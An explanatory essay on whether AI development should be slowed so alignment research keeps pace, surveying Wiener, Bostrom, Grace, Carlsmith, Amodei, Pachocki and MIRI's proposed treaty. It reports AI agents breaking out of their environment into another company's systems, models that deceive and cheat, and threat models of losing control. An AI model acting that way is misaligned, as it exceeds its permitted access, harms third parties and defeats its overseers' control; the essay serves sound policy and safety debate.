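# Should AI development slow down so that alignment can keep pace?

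## Speed, steering and the terms of the dispute

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are gaining abilities quickly, and many researchers doubt that safety work is keeping up. One proposed response is to slow AI development until it does. Supporters argue that extra time would let researchers find and fix dangerous faults before AI systems become powerful enough for those faults to do irreversible harm. Opponents argue that delay would improve safety little while postponing large benefits, or that it would let less careful developers take the lead. The argument is decades older than today's systems, but it became much more practical in 2026, when some of the leading AI companies called for limits on the pace.

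The dispute concerns capability and alignment, which can grow at different rates. *Capability* is what an AI system is able to do, whether or not anyone wants it done. *Alignment* is getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations its training did not cover. Before this problem was called alignment, Wiener (1960) warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people who start a machine too fast to interrupt had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". *Monitoring* means watching what AI systems do, and where possible how they reason, to catch misbehaviour. The *frontier* is the most capable AI systems at a given time, together with the companies that build them.

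### The stopping distance

People who favour slowing down often compare AI developers to a driver going too fast to steer or stop in time. The physics of stopping is simple enough to make the comparison exact. A driver who sees an obstacle covers some distance before touching the brake and some more while braking. If v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration, the total distance is

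d = vt + v²/(2a)

A driver rounds a bend that limits the view to 60 metres and sees an obstacle at the edge of that view. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, a standard figure in accident reconstruction, and the car brakes at 7 m/s², roughly what tyres manage on a dry road. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the car travels 30 metres before braking begins and about 29 metres afterwards, so it stops about a metre short of the obstacle. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), it would need 37.5 metres before braking and nearly 45 metres afterwards, about 82 metres in total, so it hits the obstacle at about 63 km/h. Driving 25% faster leads to a serious crash instead of a near miss, partly because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

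Neither speed is too fast in itself. On a straight road with a clear view of 200 metres, 25 m/s is unremarkable. Under the United Kingdom's Highway Code, in *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, drivers should be able to stop well within the distance they can see to be clear, and the posted limit is a maximum that may be unsafe in poor conditions. A driver who is breaking this rule could comply by driving slower, seeing farther, reacting faster or braking harder. The table shows how large each change would have to be on its own for the driver at 25 m/s.

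| What the driver changes | Value needed to stop within 60 metres | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | about 20 m/s, down from 25 | The pace at which frontier capability grows |
| Reaction time | about 0.6 seconds, down from 1.5 | The time developers and governments take to find a fault and fix it |
| Braking | about 14 m/s², up from 7 | The ability to halt: to withdraw a model or stop its development |
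| Visibility | about 82 metres, up from 60 | Monitoring, and tests that reveal problems early |

In the car, slowing down is by far the easiest of the four options. Few drivers can react in 0.6 seconds, and ordinary tyres cannot provide twice the grip. Much of the dispute is about whether slowing down is also the easiest option in AI, where it would require action by many companies and probably several governments rather than one driver.

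Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has one main worry about government, which is how slowly it reacts. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he points out that four years ago AI models could barely write a sensible line of code and that they now write most of the code at the big AI developers, while a legislature may need several years to pass a single law. The essay proposes that independent testers examine the largest models for four kinds of danger (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three), and that the government have the power to block or reverse the release of a model that fails.

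The most ambitious hope for detecting problems in AI models is interpretability, the attempt to understand a model's inner workings rather than judge it by its behaviour alone. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He would bet on a reliable way of diagnosing problems inside even very advanced models within five to ten years, but he also thought that AI systems amounting to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic had set itself the nearer goal of detecting most model problems by 2027, but on the longer estimate such systems could arrive several years before anyone can reliably diagnose them. These are one executive's forecasts, and he offered them to argue for more interpretability research, which would bring reliable diagnosis sooner. They still illustrate how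 AI could advance too fast for developers to find problems in time to stop.

The four remedies are not fully interchangeable. Wiener illustrated this with a patient who has locomotor ataxia. The patient's muscles are sound, but he cannot stand because he gets no signal from them about his body's position. Similarly, a company that can switch off a model within a minute gains little if nobody notices for six months that the model needs switching off.

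### An old image

Wiener may well have been the first to use the driving image in this debate. In the same article, adapted from a lecture of December 1959, he wrote that human slowness could nullify human control of machines. By the time a driver has sensed the danger and acted, the car may already have hit the wall. He argued that people could avoid disaster only if their understanding of their machines developed in step with the machines' performance. His evidence, modest by present standards, was that checkers programs could, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, beat the people who had written them. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

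Wiener worried about a machine that *operates* too fast for its supervisor, whereas the present dispute is mostly about how fast companies *develop* the next machine. He also discussed the speed of development, but there he saw the opposite mismatch. He thought science moved so slowly, with fifty years counting as a day, that no individual scientist could watch where it was going. He still called it naive to assume that the faster people rush to use new powers, the better. The two speeds are linked by *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does a growing share of the research that produces its successors, so that progress speeds itself up. The more of the research AI does, the more the pace of development depends on how fast machines work, and the first term of the stopping distance, vt, grows even if people react as quickly as before. The same systems might also shorten t by finding and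 fixing faults faster than people can, and it is an open question which effect will be larger.

Later writers disagreed mainly about whether technological development can be slowed. The engineer Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about machines built atom by atom, argued that it cannot. According to a review from Foresight International, the book holds that competition and the promise of benefits push technology onward, and that the chance of a fatal error rises with the pace. Since nobody can slow that pace, people must cultivate foresight to direct change more safely. In the table's terms, Drexler gave up on controlling speed and relied entirely on visibility.

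Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, drew the other conclusion from much the same fears. In an essay on genetics, nanotechnology and robotics in Wired (2000), he wrote that the world was entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". He did not think it was too late to impose limits, and he proposed relinquishment, in which people would give up developing the most dangerous technologies and limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. A reply to Joy in the collection *The Invisible Future* objected that his failure to see any controls did not mean there were none. It argued that he had overlooked the many ways in which societies respond to a technology once it starts to affect them.

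In a 2025 essay, Amodei regards the progress of AI as inexorable, but thinks people can change the order in which developers build things and the way they introduce them: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." This sounds like Drexler's position, but the essay also leaves some room for a short slowdown. Amodei suggests that if export controls on computer chips gave the United States and other democracies a lead of one or two years, they could use part of it to put interpretability on firmer ground before building the most powerful systems. Without such a lead, he expects geopolitical pressure to rule out slowing down at all.

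### Where the comparison fails

Stopping a car removes nearly all of its danger, but pausing AI development would leave existing systems running with whatever faults they have, and users would keep finding new uses for them, some harmful. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, accepts that delaying superintelligent AI would give alignment researchers more time, but observes that it would also leave humanity exposed for longer to threats such as engineered pathogens, which a well-aligned AI might help prevent. These threats are a *state risk*, which builds up with time spent in a situation. The car has only *step risk*, which comes with each advance, however long it takes. Braking hard can also make a driver lose control, and some critics of a pause fear a similar danger from an *overhang*, a stock of computing power and methods that builds up during the pause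 and allows a sudden jump when it ends.

If a driver brakes for a bend and the car behind overtakes and crashes, the careful driver has lost a few seconds but is still alive. This may not hold for the most serious AI risks, because a disaster that one developer causes could reach everybody. A company that slows down alone would avoid causing such a disaster but could still be harmed by one. Slowing down alone might even make matters worse. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists among the common objections that a campaign for restraint would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, so that reckless ones would reach advanced AI first. Grace thinks people have been far too quick to dismiss slowing down on such grounds.

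The formula is also harder to apply to AI than to driving. The driver has a speedometer and can estimate 60 metres by eye, but AI has no agreed unit of speed, and nobody knows how far ahead the obstacle is or, in the view of some sceptics, whether there is one. This disagreement is partly due to how little researchers can see of what goes on inside the models. Amodei noted in 2025 that this makes it hard both to rule out dangerous tendencies and to produce definitive evidence of them. The formula therefore cannot be used to calculate a safe pace, but it shows which quantities matter and how they trade off.

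### The ship and its rudder

People who oppose slowing down see alignment research as something like a ship's rudder. A rudder works by deflecting the water that flows past it, so a ship can steer only above a minimum speed, called steerageway. In their view, alignment research likewise works only while capability is advancing, because researchers need capable models to study.

McAleese gives some reasons to take this seriously. Many alignment experiments require an AI model, and a researcher who works years too early may choose a kind of model that has little in common with the system that eventually matters. More capable models may also understand instructions better and behave more robustly, which would make part of alignment easier. Grace reports a stronger version of the argument, that safety work is probably most useful just before somebody builds the dangerous system and may be nearly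 useless long before then.

The history of interpretability offers some support. Amodei says that from 2014 to 2020 researchers studied models that recognise images, where they could find single artificial neurons that responded to a car or a wheel. When his colleagues turned to language models, they found that most neurons mixed unrelated concepts. They and others later discovered that sparse autoencoders, a technique from signal processing, could pick out *combinations* of neurons that stood for recognisable ideas. They used the technique to find more than 30 million such features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and used another AI system to help identify what the features meant. Researchers could do this work only once language models had been built, and the labelling depended on AI good enough to do it.

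But the same history suggests that the ship was already moving fast enough to steer. Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the 30 million found in a model already on sale are at most about three per cent of that number. Researchers had years of work to do even if nobody built a more capable system. Ships also slow down in harbours, so needing some speed to steer is no argument for going as fast as possible.

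The backlog cannot show whether existing models have the faults that matter most. Some may appear only in more capable models, in which case no amount of study of today's models would find them. The best plan might be the one Grace describes as following from this view, which is to get as close to dangerous AI as possible, then stop and do the safety work there. This plan still requires stopping, and stopping would be harder than slowing down early, because developers would have to judge correctly how close they were and then stop just when continuing looked most rewarding.

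### Slower in what sense?

"Slowing down" covers several proposals that differ in severity. *Pacing* means deliberately setting how fast frontier capability grows, without necessarily stopping it. A *pause* is a stop in frontier development for a set time or until developers meet a stated condition. A *halt* is an open-ended stop that ends only when someone can show that advanced AI is safe. If nobody learns anything in the meantime, work resumes after a six-month pause but not after six months of a halt.

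Grace uses the phrase more broadly. It covers a general loss of speed, from a fall in funding for example, and a shift of effort from the riskiest research to other projects. It also covers a ban on particular kinds of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe, which for some systems might mean forever. Grace includes measures that are meant to improve safety and slow development only as a side effect. By that standard, Amodei's proposal for tests before release is a slowdown, though a limited one, because blocking a release does not by itself stop a company from developing its next model privately.

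The idea of shifting effort appeared earlier as *differential technological development*, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002). It means trying to hold back dangerous technologies while speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of the others. Bostrom argued that people will probably develop any technology with large commercial potential whatever the law says, and that no ban can be completely effective in a world of many independent powers. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal if the ban covers a self-replicating machine that could destroy the biosphere. He argued that people can still influence the rate at which technologies arrive and perhaps their order, so they should aim to have vaccines and sensors before biological weapons spread,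 and defences against hostile nanotechnology before many states can build it.

Applied to AI, this means developing alignment, monitoring and interpretability before the capabilities that make them necessary, which is more or less what Amodei means by steering the bus. But in 2002 Bostrom himself applied the idea to AI in nearly the opposite way, placing superintelligence among the technologies "especially worth promoting". He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it early would help against other risks, above all nanotechnology. Whether the principle favours slowing AI down or speeding it up therefore depends on whether one sees AI mainly as a hazard or as a protection against other hazards.

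Advancing protective research first also requires someone to separate it from other research, and in AI the two overlap. A method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully is alignment work, but it also makes the model a better product, which brings in money for the next one. Bostrom regarded advances as neutral for security if they help attack and defence equally. Much AI research may be of this sort, and where it is, the protective part can't be advanced first, so only the overall pace can be adjusted.

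### Where the two sides part

Nobody in this debate recommends driving faster than one can see. People who accept the rule still reach opposite conclusions about AI, because they answer several further questions differently:

- Is capability in fact outrunning alignment, or are monitoring and the repair of faults improving about as fast as the models?
- How much safety would extra time buy? A year is worth a lot if researchers are short of time, and much less if they are short of the right models to study.
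- What would delay cost, counting both the benefits that people would wait longer for and the risks that persist while they wait, and who would bear that cost?
- Would rival companies and countries slow down together, or would restraint by some only change who is in front?
- Can anyone measure the speed of AI well enough to write a limit, and check that others are keeping to it?

The answers depend on one another. The drawbacks of a delay matter less if each year of it removes a great deal of risk. A company that would gladly slow down with its rivals has little reason to do so if it cannot tell whether they have slowed down too, so the prospects for cooperation depend partly on the seemingly technical matter of measurement.

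## The case for slowing down, and the case for stopping

The core argument for slowing down is that more capable AI systems can do more damage when they go wrong, so developers need more safety at each step, and safety work takes time. If capability rises faster than safety work can follow, developers will eventually build a system that they do not know how to make safe. To avoid this, they should increase capability only as fast as safety work can keep up.

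Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, develops the argument in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. One of the essays, *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), defines an AI developer's *capability frontier* as the most powerful systems it has built so far, and its *safety range* as the most powerful systems it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. *Safety progress* widens the range, *risk evaluation* is how the developer finds where the range ends, and *capability restraint* is the ability to hold back or change course before that point. Carlsmith compares the situation to exploring a dark cave, parts of which are covered in a slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly and a weak flashlight for finding it, but they also need the self-control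 to wait until they have cleared the way.

Pausing AI development reduces the risk from misalignment only if researchers use the time for alignment research. Much of the disagreement about slowing down is over how effective that research can be while AI capabilities aren't advancing.

Other people reject the argument at the start because they do not believe humans could lose control of AI. In his 2026 essay on capability restraint, Carlsmith sets them aside and addresses those who accept that, in some realistic scenarios, humanity dies unless it slows AI down considerably. If they still oppose slowing down, he writes, then for those scenarios "our plan is to die". This is a powerful line, but it is fair only if restraint would work and would not create a comparable danger. Carlsmith knows this and spends most of the essay on those two conditions.

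### A linear illustration

A simple model makes it easier to see what the argument depends on. The numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody knows how to measure the quantities they represent.

Let C be the capability of the frontier, starting from zero today, and let t be the time in years. Suppose that the safety needed is also C, and that the safety available is

αt + βC

Here α is the progress that comes with time, as researchers think, build tools and run experiments on the models they have. β is the progress that comes with capability, because better models are more informative to study and more useful as research assistants. Safety keeps up as long as αt + βC is at least as large as C. If β is below 1, this gives a speed limit:

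C/t ≤ α/(1 − β)

With α = 0.3 a year and β = 0.5, the limit is 0.6 units of capability a year. If developers instead advance at 1 unit a year, capability after two years is 2, but the safety available is only 0.6 + 1 = 1.6, a shortfall of 0.4. Developers who kept to the limit would reach the same capability with no shortfall after three years and four months, sixteen months later. The table shows the results for other values.

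| α (per year) | β | Highest safe speed (per year) | Shortfall after two years at speed 1 | Time needed to reach capability 2 safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.3 years |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | none | 1.3 years |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 10 years |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | never |

Two people who disagree only about β could draw opposite conclusions. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 lifts the limit above developers' current speed, and the case for slowing down disappears. If α is zero, slowing down does not reduce the shortfall, which is 1.0 at capability 2 whether developers took two years to get there or twenty. People who believe this and still fear the shortfall should ask for a ceiling on capability rather than a slower pace.

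The real relationships are surely not linear. The safety needed may jump when AI systems become able to resist correction, and α probably grows with capability, if only because AI can do alignment research itself. Carlsmith puts great weight on automating alignment research because human researchers are scarce and slow. But he points out that the time available still matters even if AI does nearly all the alignment work. Automation raises both the safe speed and the actual speed, so it narrows the gap only if it helps safety research more than capability research.

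### Why few people considered it

For years, people who worried about AI catastrophe seldom discussed slowing AI down. In 2022, Grace described how they had spent about 15 years trying to design a safe superintelligence while dismissing a slowdown as too ambitious because it would require coordinating so many people. Her strongest view was that they should not apply such different standards to the two projects. It is far from obvious that coordination is harder than building machines that are acceptably safe despite being able to take over the world, and doing so before anyone else builds dangerous ones.

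Grace also suspected that people tend to dismiss any obstacle that is less than total. They reason that AI research cannot stop for ever, so stopping it gains no time, or that a regulation would miss some dangerous projects, so it is worthless. She thought even a couple of years could be worth a lot. Safety research would continue at its existing rate. Relations between countries might improve, and public opinion can shift within weeks when evidence accumulates, as it did in February 2020. A year's delay also gives the world another eight billion person-years, and only a tiny share of them would have to go to something useful. All of this belongs in α, and much of it can happen without an AI model to study.

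Grace uses penicillin to challenge the common reply that economic forces make valuable technologies more or less inevitable. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. The example suggests that incentives are weaker than people assume, but it is a case of neglect, and nobody is neglecting AI. Her examples of deliberate restraint, such as the worldwide reluctance to clone humans, are closer to what a slowdown would require.

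She also thought the phrase "slowing down AI" made people picture either sabotage or a miraculous world government, when many of the options are rather dull. For example, companies could agree in advance on what would make them stop a line of research. She concluded that the first guess about whether to try such measures should be a strong "probably", though she could still see herself going either way on particular ones.

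Grace also guessed, though she admitted she had little evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would produce a decent slowdown. In 2026 there was a chance to test something like this guess.

### The view from inside the companies

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement that gathered 1,386 signatures. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. They write that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capability might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They argue that society may need the option to buy time, but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone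 at once. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

The statement's signatories are asking for what Carlsmith calls "building the brakes", not for anyone to slow down now. In *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a comparison by Daniel Eth, who writes about AI safety. Eth compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to a car that is doing 65 miles an hour, at least not one that the driver cannot turn off. Mowshowitz adds that most signatories want AI to progress at least as fast as their opponents want it to. He thinks the opponents have in mind a pace that is fast by historical standards, while the signatories mostly want to avoid a far faster one. If he is right, some of the disagreement is about forecasts. People who do not expect AI research to automate itself do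 not foresee that much faster pace, so they take the statement as a request to slow down.

The request is modest enough to attract people who disagree about what should happen next. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that the world is in a "deadly race" and must coordinate to slow it. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, warned that the effort works only if it is international, and that bad implementation could make things worse. OpenAI itself said that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future", in a response Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatures are good evidence that many people close to the technology, some with a large financial stake in it, think the ability to slow down is worth having, but it is unclear how many of them would slow down today.

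In *An Alien Mind*, published in September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He wants developers to steer research so that alignment and monitoring improve alongside capability, and to coordinate to slow development until they have confidence in those measures.

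He favours steering because most concrete progress on alignment has been "very intertwined" with progress in AI generally. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers, was an advance in alignment and was also key to building the early AI assistants. Chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, became possible only once models reasoned this way. So Pachocki evidently thinks that β is well above zero, and a complete stop would sacrifice that progress. But he also warns that alignment may not advance sufficiently faster than general intelligence, so he does not trust β to be enough on its own.

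He sees defence as the one strong argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. The world will need powerful, aligned AI to secure its infrastructure against other AI, and to guard against rogue agents and engineered pathogens. He insists that this need must not excuse recklessness, but does not say how much speed it would justify.

OpenAI's behaviour has been mixed. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the company paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke out of their intended environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Yet OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, a model with major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity, three days before Pachocki's essay appeared. Pachocki also says that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay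 at the frontier, although he doubts that greatly accelerating the field is the right collective choice. A company can consistently want everyone to slow down and be unwilling to do it alone, so his essay is a poor guide to what OpenAI will do without an agreement. Grace's guess has also been too hopeful so far, since many of the leaders are convinced and are still racing.

Carlsmith explains why a single company can reduce the danger only to a limited extent. If it is ahead, it can slow down for as long as its lead lasts, which he calls "burning a lead". But if every company is racing, even to gain a lead it can burn later, that lead may be short. A company can also drop out and publish its safety research for others to use, but the companies that keep racing will still create the danger it wanted to avoid.

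### What changed Amodei's mind

In 2025, Amodei thought a short slowdown was possible only if democracies had a lead they could give up. By September 2026, he wrote that "we must slow the pace". Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two things convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which persuaded him that more capable agents could cause catastrophic damage if they were no better aligned than the ones involved. He feared that such agents might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

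He still thinks that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one, because there was little use for the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and had little ability to deceive, cheat or carry out cyberattacks, so working on their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If developers gained even a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment, he believes they could greatly reduce the risk.

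In effect, Amodei is saying that α was close to zero in 2023 and is large now. This is a coherent reason to change his mind, but a critic could use the same reasoning to say that researchers are still experimenting on bacteria if the systems of 2030 differ from today's as much as today's differ from those of 2023. He would presumably answer that current models already deceive and cheat, so researchers can study these faults directly. That seems right for the faults seen so far, but it is less reassuring about any that have yet to appear.

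His 2023 judgement also depends on the assumption that experiments on models are the main use of extra time. According to Grace, there were other uses. People could have started designing tools for pacing AI development without a more capable model. He and 1,385 other signatories said in 2026 that the world still lacked those tools. A pause in 2023 might have left governments better prepared even if it taught researchers little about alignment.

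Amodei proposes that companies keep training models but take adequate time to align and safeguard each one, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. He expects that progress will still seem fast.

### A steady slowdown or a pause

People who agree that AI is moving too fast may still disagree about whether to slow it steadily or pause it for a while. One argument for slowing steadily is that it avoids the hard choice of when a pause should begin and end. If a pause begins too early, researchers spend it studying the wrong models, and if it begins too late, the harm may already have happened. There is also no agreed test for when it should end. A slowdown could begin as soon as governments can arrange it and continue until superintelligence arrives. It might, for example, spread the progress AI made in 2025 over five to ten years.

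In the linear model, racing and then pausing takes as long as keeping to a steady pace. Developers who race at speed 1 for two years build up a safety shortfall of 0.4. A pause closes this at 0.3 a year, so it takes sixteen months, and they finish after three years and four months. Developers who keep to a speed of 0.6 reach the same capability at the same time. But racing leaves a safety shortfall until the pause ends, which the steady pace avoids. If systems can do serious harm along the way, this is a strong argument for the steady pace.

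Supporters of a pause reply that a slowdown replaces the problem of timing with the problem of choosing a rate. Choosing the right rate requires knowing α and β, which nobody does. If governments set the limit at 0.8 when it should be 0.6, the shortfall still grows by 0.1 a year. A pause is simpler to write into law and easier to check, and governments can lift it if researchers cannot make progress without better models. All this is true, but a rate that is somewhat too high does its damage gradually, and governments can lower it when they see signs of trouble. The case for a steady slowdown therefore depends on risk evaluation good enough to detect those signs.

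Timing also matters for a steady slowdown. If safety work is most useful shortly before dangerous systems arrive, as in the argument Grace reports, and the world will tolerate only a certain amount of delay, it would be better to save most of that delay for later. But Carlsmith mentions that the world may become a more dangerous place to wait as AI enables more people to make biological weapons, which favours starting any pause early.

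Carlsmith is wary of picturing a slowdown as one long pause in which researchers make a lot of progress on alignment before the race resumes. He would prefer something like the responsible scaling policies that some AI companies have adopted, under which a company may move to the next level of capability only when it has the safety measures for it. At each level, the people in charge would decide whether further delay was worthwhile. The result would be a series of short pauses, and in the model the average speed still could not exceed 0.6. Deciding when to end a pause would still be difficult, but the decisions would be smaller and more frequent, so each mistake should do less harm.

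### The case for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, believes that all of this falls short. It thinks that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. Its technical governance team has drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for the United States and China to sign and other countries to join later. MIRI's article *The Coalition* describes the purpose as preventing superintelligence until people can build it safely, since the world is "not remotely prepared" for it.

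The treaty would do much more than freeze AI where it is. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, it would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that make up training. By 2023 GPT-4 had become the first model to use more than ten times that amount, and by 2025 about 30 models had done so. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips, because these would let people build dangerous systems with less computing power. Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis would remain legal, and an international body could authorise some specialised training, including for safety.

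The Statement on Superintelligence, a public appeal from October 2025 with a similar aim, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The ban would halt work on superintelligence but not all frontier development, so a signatory can also favour slowing down on the way there. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, by one signatory, proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. Recursive self-improvement depends heavily on huge additions of computing power, so even a rough limit would delay it considerably.

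MIRI thinks pacing is not enough mainly because some mistakes allow no second attempt. The 2025 draft distinguishes dangers that humanity could probably survive, however terrible, from AI systems that could permanently disempower it. Going slower helps when people can learn from their errors, so it helps much less if they cannot recover from the first serious one. The linear model does not capture this, because it counts a shortfall of 0.1 as a quarter as bad as one of 0.4. If there is a threshold beyond which a misaligned system can no longer be stopped, any shortfall at that point may be fatal. Developers should then stay well short of the threshold until they are confident they can cross it safely, because no speed of approach makes up for not knowing how.

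The other reason is pessimism about alignment research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's best-known figures, doubt that people of present intelligence can solve the problem. Carlsmith reports that they would use the time to enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. On this view, α is tiny no matter what today's researchers do, so the safe speed is close to zero, and the kind of slowdown Amodei proposes would only postpone the disaster.

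Some positions fall between slowing down and stopping. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group known for a grim forecast of AI development it published in 2025, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 but accepts that people cannot prevent it for ever. To an AI company this delay might feel much like a halt, but the group treats the arrival of superintelligence as something to prepare for.

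### How advocates of pacing answer

Amodei answers mainly that not building the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. MIRI would reply that its proposed treaty includes China, and that nobody would gain from a catastrophe. So Amodei's objection is strongest against a halt by one country or a group of democracies, and much weaker against MIRI's treaty.

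Carlsmith's objections go deeper, partly because he shares MIRI's concern about losing control. He doubts that a halt could last long enough, citing an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance has halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a leader that had stopped in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. These figures may be too pessimistic, because progress would probably slow with fewer people working on AI and less computing power for experiments. MIRI's restrictions on research are meant to prevent such progress. But Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to be sure that nobody anywhere was secretly improving algorithms would itself be frightening. He expects that a large coalition could hold AI back for at least a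 few years, and perhaps a good deal longer, but he doubts it could do so for decades.

This matters because MIRI's plan may well need decades. Carlsmith guesses that enhancing human intelligence biologically would take more than ten years, including the time for the enhanced people to grow up and do the work. Copying human brains into computers would produce faster researchers, but he thinks this technology is also far off. If a halt will last only a few years, its best use is alignment research on actual AI systems, much of it done by AI. A treaty that stops nearly everything would then prevent the work it was meant to allow time for.

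Carlsmith also thinks that some advocates of a halt set the standard for ending it too high, for example by demanding something like a formal proof of safety. Waiting has its own risks. He assumes that an average person has about a 0.75% chance of dying in a given year, that the chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe unrelated to AI is about 0.1% a year, and that safe superintelligence would remove both risks. On these assumptions, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations. He finds a reduction of this size easy to believe for the first few years, when researchers would be making the easiest discoveries, but less so for later decades. If the total risk from misalignment were only 1%, the 0.1-point threshold would justify at most ten years of delay, and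 the 1-point threshold at most one.

MIRI can fairly reply that its estimate of the risk is far above 1%. If catastrophe is the most likely outcome, even a long halt could pass Carlsmith's test, as long as the risk kept falling during the halt. The two disagree mainly about whether it would. Carlsmith expects research on present kinds of AI to reduce the risk fairly quickly at first, and MIRI's leaders mostly do not. The evidence cannot yet settle this, because nobody has either succeeded or failed at aligning a superhuman system.

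Slowing down and stopping are both politically awkward. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in the published version of MIRI's agreement, believe it would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but they concede that the political will does not exist. MIRI notes in its summary that political will often appears suddenly, for example after a near miss. It outlines a gradual route that starts with the United States and China promising not to use AI to attack each other's critical infrastructure, then moves through exchanges of information to verified limits on training. The early stages of this route look much like pacing. Carlsmith admits that a bare halt has the advantage of simplicity and might be worth having if further progress were dangerous enough.

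So people on both sides could support many of the same early measures, and they differ more about where to put their own effort. Carlsmith wants serious work on restraint, including its most ambitious international forms. But he rejects the advice that people concerned about AI safety should give up technical alignment research and devote themselves to a ban, a view he considers close to Yudkowsky and Soares's. He argues that this would make sense only for someone highly confident that humanity won't survive without a ban lasting several decades.

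## The case for keeping up the pace

Many opponents of a pause fear AI themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate whose participants all thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world. They disagreed about whether a pause was possible, and whether it would make things better or worse. Other opponents doubt that the technology is advancing uncontrollably, or think its benefits justify the danger. These views partly contradict one another, so an argument that rebuts one may not rebut another.

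### How a pause could backfire

Critics in the 2023 debate argued that governments would probably introduce a different pause from the one campaigners wanted. They expected it to cover only some Western countries, and to restrict the training of models but not the development of better chips. They argued that such a pause would weaken alignment research, lead to a sudden jump in capability, and drive AI development underground or abroad.

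The critics worried that a pause would hold back alignment research, which depends on trial and error. Nobody gets a complex system right the first time, so researchers need to find a fault, correct it and check again. A pause would have left them doing this on models no better than GPT-4, the leading model of the time, which the critics thought was already fairly well aligned. They pointed out that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. Those researchers mostly produced theory, much of which the critics thought had aged badly.

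The critics were also optimistic about training. Developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which no parent or teacher can do with a child's brain. The standard training method, gradient descent, repeatedly calculates how to adjust each number to improve the model's performance and changes them all slightly. The critics thought a secret plan to harm people would be unlikely to survive this process, because it would not improve the model's score and training tends to favour the simplest solution that performs well.

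The complaint about weak models is much less convincing now, because a pause today would leave researchers with models that deceive, cheat and break into other companies' computers, and with agents that could do much of the research. The optimism about training is also harder to justify. Pachocki reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident followed a rule against manipulating people into giving them access, but violated the spirit of other values they had been taught. He also warns that a model trained hard enough on very difficult objectives can learn to twist its well-meaning thoughts to justify whatever achieves the objective. In that case the bad reasoning does raise the score, so training reinforces it.

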